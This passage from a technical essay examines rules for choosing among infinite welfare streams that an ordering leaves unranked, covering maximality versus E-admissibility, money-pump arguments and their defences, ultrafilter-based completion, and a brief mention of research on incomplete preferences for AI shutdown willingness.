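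Some gaps can't be filled if the designer wants permutation invariance, a stronger form of impartiality. It requires the ranking of two worlds to stay the same when both are reordered in the same way. Suppose people 3, 6, 9, … have welfare 1 in world p, people 1, 4, 7, … have welfare 1 in world q, and everyone else has 0. Exchanging these two groups turns each world into the other, so neither can rank higher, and they must tie or be unranked. The same is true of p and q⁺, a world like q except that person 2 also has welfare 1. If both pairs tied, q and q⁺ would tie too, which violates strong Pareto. At least one pair is therefore unranked.

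*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) shows that, in its main setting, no ranking that satisfies permutation invariance, strong Pareto and a technical independence condition can rank more pairs of worlds than Lauwers's first method does with total welfare. The result doesn't hold when a single world can contain infinitely many welfare levels.

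### Rules for unranked options

Suppose an agent has finitely many options and ranks them by overtaking. The most permissive rule, maximality, allows any option that no other option overtakes. A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if it is best on at least one free ultrafilter. Both rules come from the theory of imprecise probability, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions instead of one. *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (2011) credits E-admissibility to Levi.

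*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) defines both rules, and the definitions differ in the order of their quantifiers. Maximality allows a different ultrafilter for each rival, while E-admissibility requires a single ultrafilter under which the option is at least as good as every rival. Stated without ultrafilters, maximality requires that, for each rival, the option's running total be at least as high as the rival's at infinitely many horizons. E-admissibility requires infinitely many horizons at which the option's total is at least as high as every rival's at once.

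With two options the rules coincide, as *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) notes. With three they can differ.

| Option | Stream | Lead over 3, 3, 3, … |
|---|---|---|
| P | 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, … | 3, 0, 3, 0, 3, … |
| Q | 3, 6, 0, 6, 0, … | 0, 3, 0, 3, 0, … |
| R | 5, 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, … |

Maximality is the better rule for this choice because it allows all three options, while E-admissibility excludes R. E-admissibility does so because P is ahead at every odd horizon and Q at every even one. This seems wrong, since R is never more than 1 behind the leader, while P and Q are repeatedly 3 behind. In imprecise probability, the two rules agree once the agent can also randomise between its options. They still disagree here because no random mixture of P and Q overtakes R. Any such mixture is on average at least 1.5 behind the leader at either the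 odd or the even horizons.

The designer could use discount factors instead of ultrafilters and allow any option that is best for at least one δ between, say, 0.99 and 0.9999. To find such an option, the machine only has to pick one δ and calculate which option is best. One ultrafilter would also be enough for E-admissibility, but no machine can calculate with it. Like all discounting, this approach violates finite anonymity.

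An agent can also keep a default option unless it prefers an alternative. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) calls this inertia and attributes it to Bewley. This rule suits a machine that compares worlds by searching for proofs, because the machine keeps the default until it proves an alternative is better. The machine may miss improvements, but if its proofs are sound, it never switches to a worse option.

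Using near-term welfare to choose between unranked worlds can produce cyclic preferences. Take the worlds x and y, where x's running total repeatedly rises above y's and falls below it by ever larger margins. Over the first ten positions, x has a total of 9 and y has 1. Let z be the same as x, except that it has 0 at positions 1 to 9 and 10 extra units at position 11. From position 11 on, z's running total is one unit higher than x's, so the agent prefers z to x, but y is unranked against both. If the agent settles unranked pairs by the first ten positions, it prefers x to y (9 against 1) and y to z (1 against 0). Someone could then repeatedly trade it from x to z, from z to y, and from y back to x, charging a small fee each time.

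If the agent first applies overtaking to the whole menu of x, y and z, and then applies near-term welfare only to the options that remain, it rules out x and picks y. Its choices still cycle if it compares the options two at a time. Lauwers suggests a two-step procedure that avoids the cycle because its first step is a complete ranking with many ties instead of an incomplete one. For example, streams could be ranked by their lower limit and then, if those are equal, by their discounted sum. That ranking is complete, transitive and explicit, and it satisfies strong Pareto, but the second step violates finite anonymity.

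Finally, the agent can refer unranked choices to people. They may have reasons that the ranking leaves out, but their answers may not be consistent or impartial. The agent also has to recognise that the options are unranked. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists lack of time and the amount of computation required among the reasons a comparison may remain unresolved, and an agent often can't tell an unfinished comparison from a real gap in the ranking. It will therefore refer some choices that the ranking settles.

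In the table, a rule keeps strong Pareto if it never picks an option when a Pareto-better one is available. It keeps finite anonymity if swapping finitely many positions within an option never affects whether the agent may choose it.

| Rule for two options | Strong Pareto | Finite anonymity | Computability for worlds given by programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality or E-admissibility | yes | yes | not limit computable |
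| Best for some δ below 1 | yes | no | limit computable if welfare has known bounds, computable within a margin |
| Inertia | yes | yes | not limit computable, but a proof search is a safe substitute |
| Overtaking, then near-term welfare | yes | no | first step not limit computable, second step simple arithmetic |
| Overtaking, then referral to people | yes | depends on the people | first step not limit computable |

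A machine that only has to choose an acceptable option, without ranking the options or knowing why its choice is acceptable, also fails for some pairs of worlds. Versions of the programs F and G can run this machine and make the world it doesn't choose overtake the one it does.

### Gambles between unranked worlds

Averaging each gamble's streams and applying overtaking to the averages can still rank gambles when some outcomes are unranked, but the agent may then prefer a gamble to a world without preferring either of the gamble's possible outcomes to that world. Consider x, y and a world with welfare 0.4 at every position. The running averages of x and y both swing between about 1/11 and 10/11, so neither is ranked against the constant world. But x and y add up to 1 at every position, so a fair coin toss between them has the average stream ½, ½, ½, …. This overtakes 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, …, so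 the agent prefers the coin toss to the constant world.

This violates Negative Dominance (Lederman, 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*), the principle that if one gamble is better than another, at least one of its outcomes must be better than at least one of the other's. In Lederman's example, a consumer can't say whether gaining four apples is worth losing two oranges, or whether gaining four oranges is worth losing two apples. A fair coin toss between these trades gives an expected gain of one apple and one orange, which the consumer would like, but they don't prefer either trade to no trade.

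Lederman proves that, when there are enough unranked outcomes, Negative Dominance conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and constructs a consistent theory with a weaker form of independence. Averaging streams preserves independence rather than Negative Dominance.

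Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the opposite choice. Suppose one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and another offers a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5. Someone who values money and holidays linearly can prefer the first job, because it offers more of both than the toss does on average, without preferring it to either possible result of the toss. Francis and Gustafsson argue that Negative Dominance puts too much weight on overall rankings and too little on the reasons behind them.

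The argument is even stronger for infinite worlds. On every ultrafilter, the values of the gamble's two outcomes, x and y, add up to ω, so at least one of them is worth ω/2 or more, which is above the constant world's 0.4ω. But neither outcome beats the constant world on every ultrafilter, so neither is ranked above it.

Averaging also gives the answer that Francis and Gustafsson favour in cases of opaque sweetening. Suppose one gamble gives world x on heads and world y on tails, while another gives y on heads and x on tails, plus one extra unit of welfare either way. However the coin lands, the two outcomes are unranked. But the second gamble offers better versions of the same worlds with the same probabilities, and its average stream overtakes the first gamble's.

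### The exploitation argument

The main objection to maximality is that it allows an agent to give up welfare for nothing. Suppose the agent holds A and someone offers B in exchange. Overtaking leaves the pair unranked, so the agent may accept. The next offer is A⁻ = ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is A with half a unit less at the first position. The lead of A⁻ over B alternates between ½ and −½, so the agent may accept this too and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A.

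With A and B, the agent can lose at most one unit through repeated use of the trick, because B becomes better than A once A has lost more than one unit. The possible loss is unlimited with x and y, since no finite loss settles which is better. Wentworth and Lorell conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another the agent could have followed.

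But maximality only permits these trades. The agent could refuse either one without going against its preferences. Gustafsson acknowledges this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and constructs a sequence meant to force the loss. The agent holds x and receives four offers in turn, and the sequence ends when it accepts one:

1. x with one unit less
2. x with two units less
3. y
4. y with one unit less

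Gustafsson's agent keeps x if it refuses all four offers. It reasons backwards and follows a precautionary rule of avoiding any path that could end worse than an available alternative and couldn't end better. At the fourth offer it might accept or refuse, since x and the reduced y are unranked. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to the reduced y and couldn't lead to anything better than y, so the agent would accept y. At the second offer, it would therefore choose between y and x less two units, and might take either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to x less two units and couldn't lead to anything better than x less one unit, so the agent accepts the first offer and loses a unit.

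The precautionary rule is the weak point, because the agent controls its later choices. It could plan to refuse all four offers, and no refusal would go against its preferences. Gustafsson's argument also requires that if a pair stays unranked after a small loss to one option, it stays unranked after a small loss to the other. That is true of x and y but not of A and B. Any loss to B puts A ahead, because A's running total is never behind B's.

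*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a defence in which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent would refuse A⁻, which is worse than A. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

Gustafsson objects that once A is no longer available, it is a sunk cost, and only the remaining options should matter. This objection would be strong if the policy made the agent reject a better option because of its past. But the policy only decides between options that the agent's preferences leave open, so following it never makes the agent choose an option it considers worse.

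Another defence is to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem. This matters less for a machine, which a designer can program to follow its plan. A bigger problem is that every plan may be worse than some other plan, as when acting one step later is always better but never acting is worst.

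*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) describes an agent that combines planning with memory. From the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that it never previously ranked below another of them. The article proves that this agent is neither forced nor permitted to take losses, even under uncertainty. It also finds that when agents don't foresee what choices they will face, their past choices fill no gaps in their preferences unless new options appear, and some gaps always remain.

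These defences assume that the agent can recognise when an offer is worse than something it refused. For A and A⁻ this takes one subtraction, because they differ at a single known position. If the offers are arbitrary programs, no machine can always do this. An exploiter could then hide a loss in a description too complicated for the agent to analyse, but a complete ranking wouldn't protect the agent from this either.

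### Completing the ranking as needed

Gustafsson points out that an agent can have complete preferences without storing a preference for every pair of worlds, just as a calculator stores a method for adding numbers rather than every sum. This suggests a compromise in which the agent starts with overtaking and declares a set of positions large or small only when a choice depends on it.

Its declarations must be consistent with some free ultrafilter. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams: maximal anonymity*, uses the relevant condition, the finite intersection property. For a free ultrafilter, it requires any finite number of sets declared large to have infinitely many positions in common. The agent can therefore keep track of the overlap C of all the sets it has declared large so far. When a new set E comes up, there are three possibilities:

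- If only finitely many members of C are in E, then E has to be small.
- If only finitely many members of C are outside E, then E has to be large.
- Otherwise the agent is free to decide.

Suppose that, when free to decide, it declares a set large if this favours the new option over the status quo. The status quo is 2, 2, 2, …, and two alternatives are available:

W₁ = 1, 2, 4, 0, 2, 4, 0, 2, 4, …

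W₂ = 3, 0, 2, 4, 0, 2, 4, 0, 2, …

The running total of W₁ is one ahead of the status quo at positions 3, 6, 9, … and one behind elsewhere, while W₂'s is one ahead at positions 1, 4, 7, … and one behind elsewhere. If someone offers W₁ first, the agent declares the multiples of 3 large and accepts. The positions 1, 4, 7, … then have to be small, so W₂ ranks below the status quo. If W₂ comes first, the agent reaches the opposite ranking. Two copies of the same program can therefore disagree permanently, and anyone who controls the order of the questions can influence the answers.

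An agent that forgot its first declaration might rank both alternatives above the status quo. It would then also have to rank a coin toss between them above the status quo. But the average running total of that gamble never exceeds the status quo's, and it is one lower at every third position.

The agent has to keep track of its declarations and also know whether the overlap is infinite, which no program can determine for every computable set. Suppose E is the set of numbers n such that a program Q lists a new number at step n. If the agent declares E large and Q's list is finite, it has declared a finite set large. It may never find out, since Q could always list another number later. Always answering "small" doesn't help, because the next question may be about the complement of E. Mihara's voting rule uses the same procedure with a fixed list of sets and needs a double halting oracle for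 the same reason.

For streams made of repeating blocks, the relevant sets also repeat, so a program can check every overlap. But in this case the designer can avoid the dependence on order by declaring in advance that the multiples of every whole number are large.

### Arbitrary completeness or honest gaps

An agent with a complete ranking doesn't need to remember what it has refused, and it can follow maximality without being vulnerable to the trades from A to B to A⁻. If the ranking comes from a single ultrafilter, the agent can also calculate expected values and compare the sizes of differences in value. Agents that share the ranking will agree. Arbitrariness isn't always a defect, since people benefit from agreeing on which side of the road to drive on, even though either side would do.

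An arbitrary ranking of infinite worlds can have much larger consequences than an arbitrary traffic rule. Under many ultrafilters, the values of x and y differ by an infinite amount. An agent using one of these would accept any finite loss, such as a famine, to get the world it ranks higher, and a different ultrafilter could make it accept the same loss to get the other. An agent whose ranking has a gap between x and y has no reason to accept a loss for either.

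If an incomplete ranking leaves x with a famine unranked against y, maximality allows the agent to choose x with the famine. The agent would refuse if x without the famine were also available, but when y is the only alternative, the ranking gives it no reason to avoid the famine. An agent with a complete ranking may do no better, because its arbitrary preference for x could require the same choice.

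Lauwers regards incompleteness as a consequence of being unbiased and argues that only explicit criteria belong in the debate. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that cases in which a small improvement fails to settle a comparison need not threaten rational choice. Some AI safety researchers want agents to have incomplete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports a proposal by Elliott Thornley that relies on such preferences to make an agent willing to shut down when someone presses a button.

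For a machine to rank every pair of worlds, its designer has to restrict the class of worlds or give up either strong Pareto or finite anonymity. The designer can keep both axioms by leaving some pairs unranked, but the machine will still fail to identify some of the rankings that overtaking provides.
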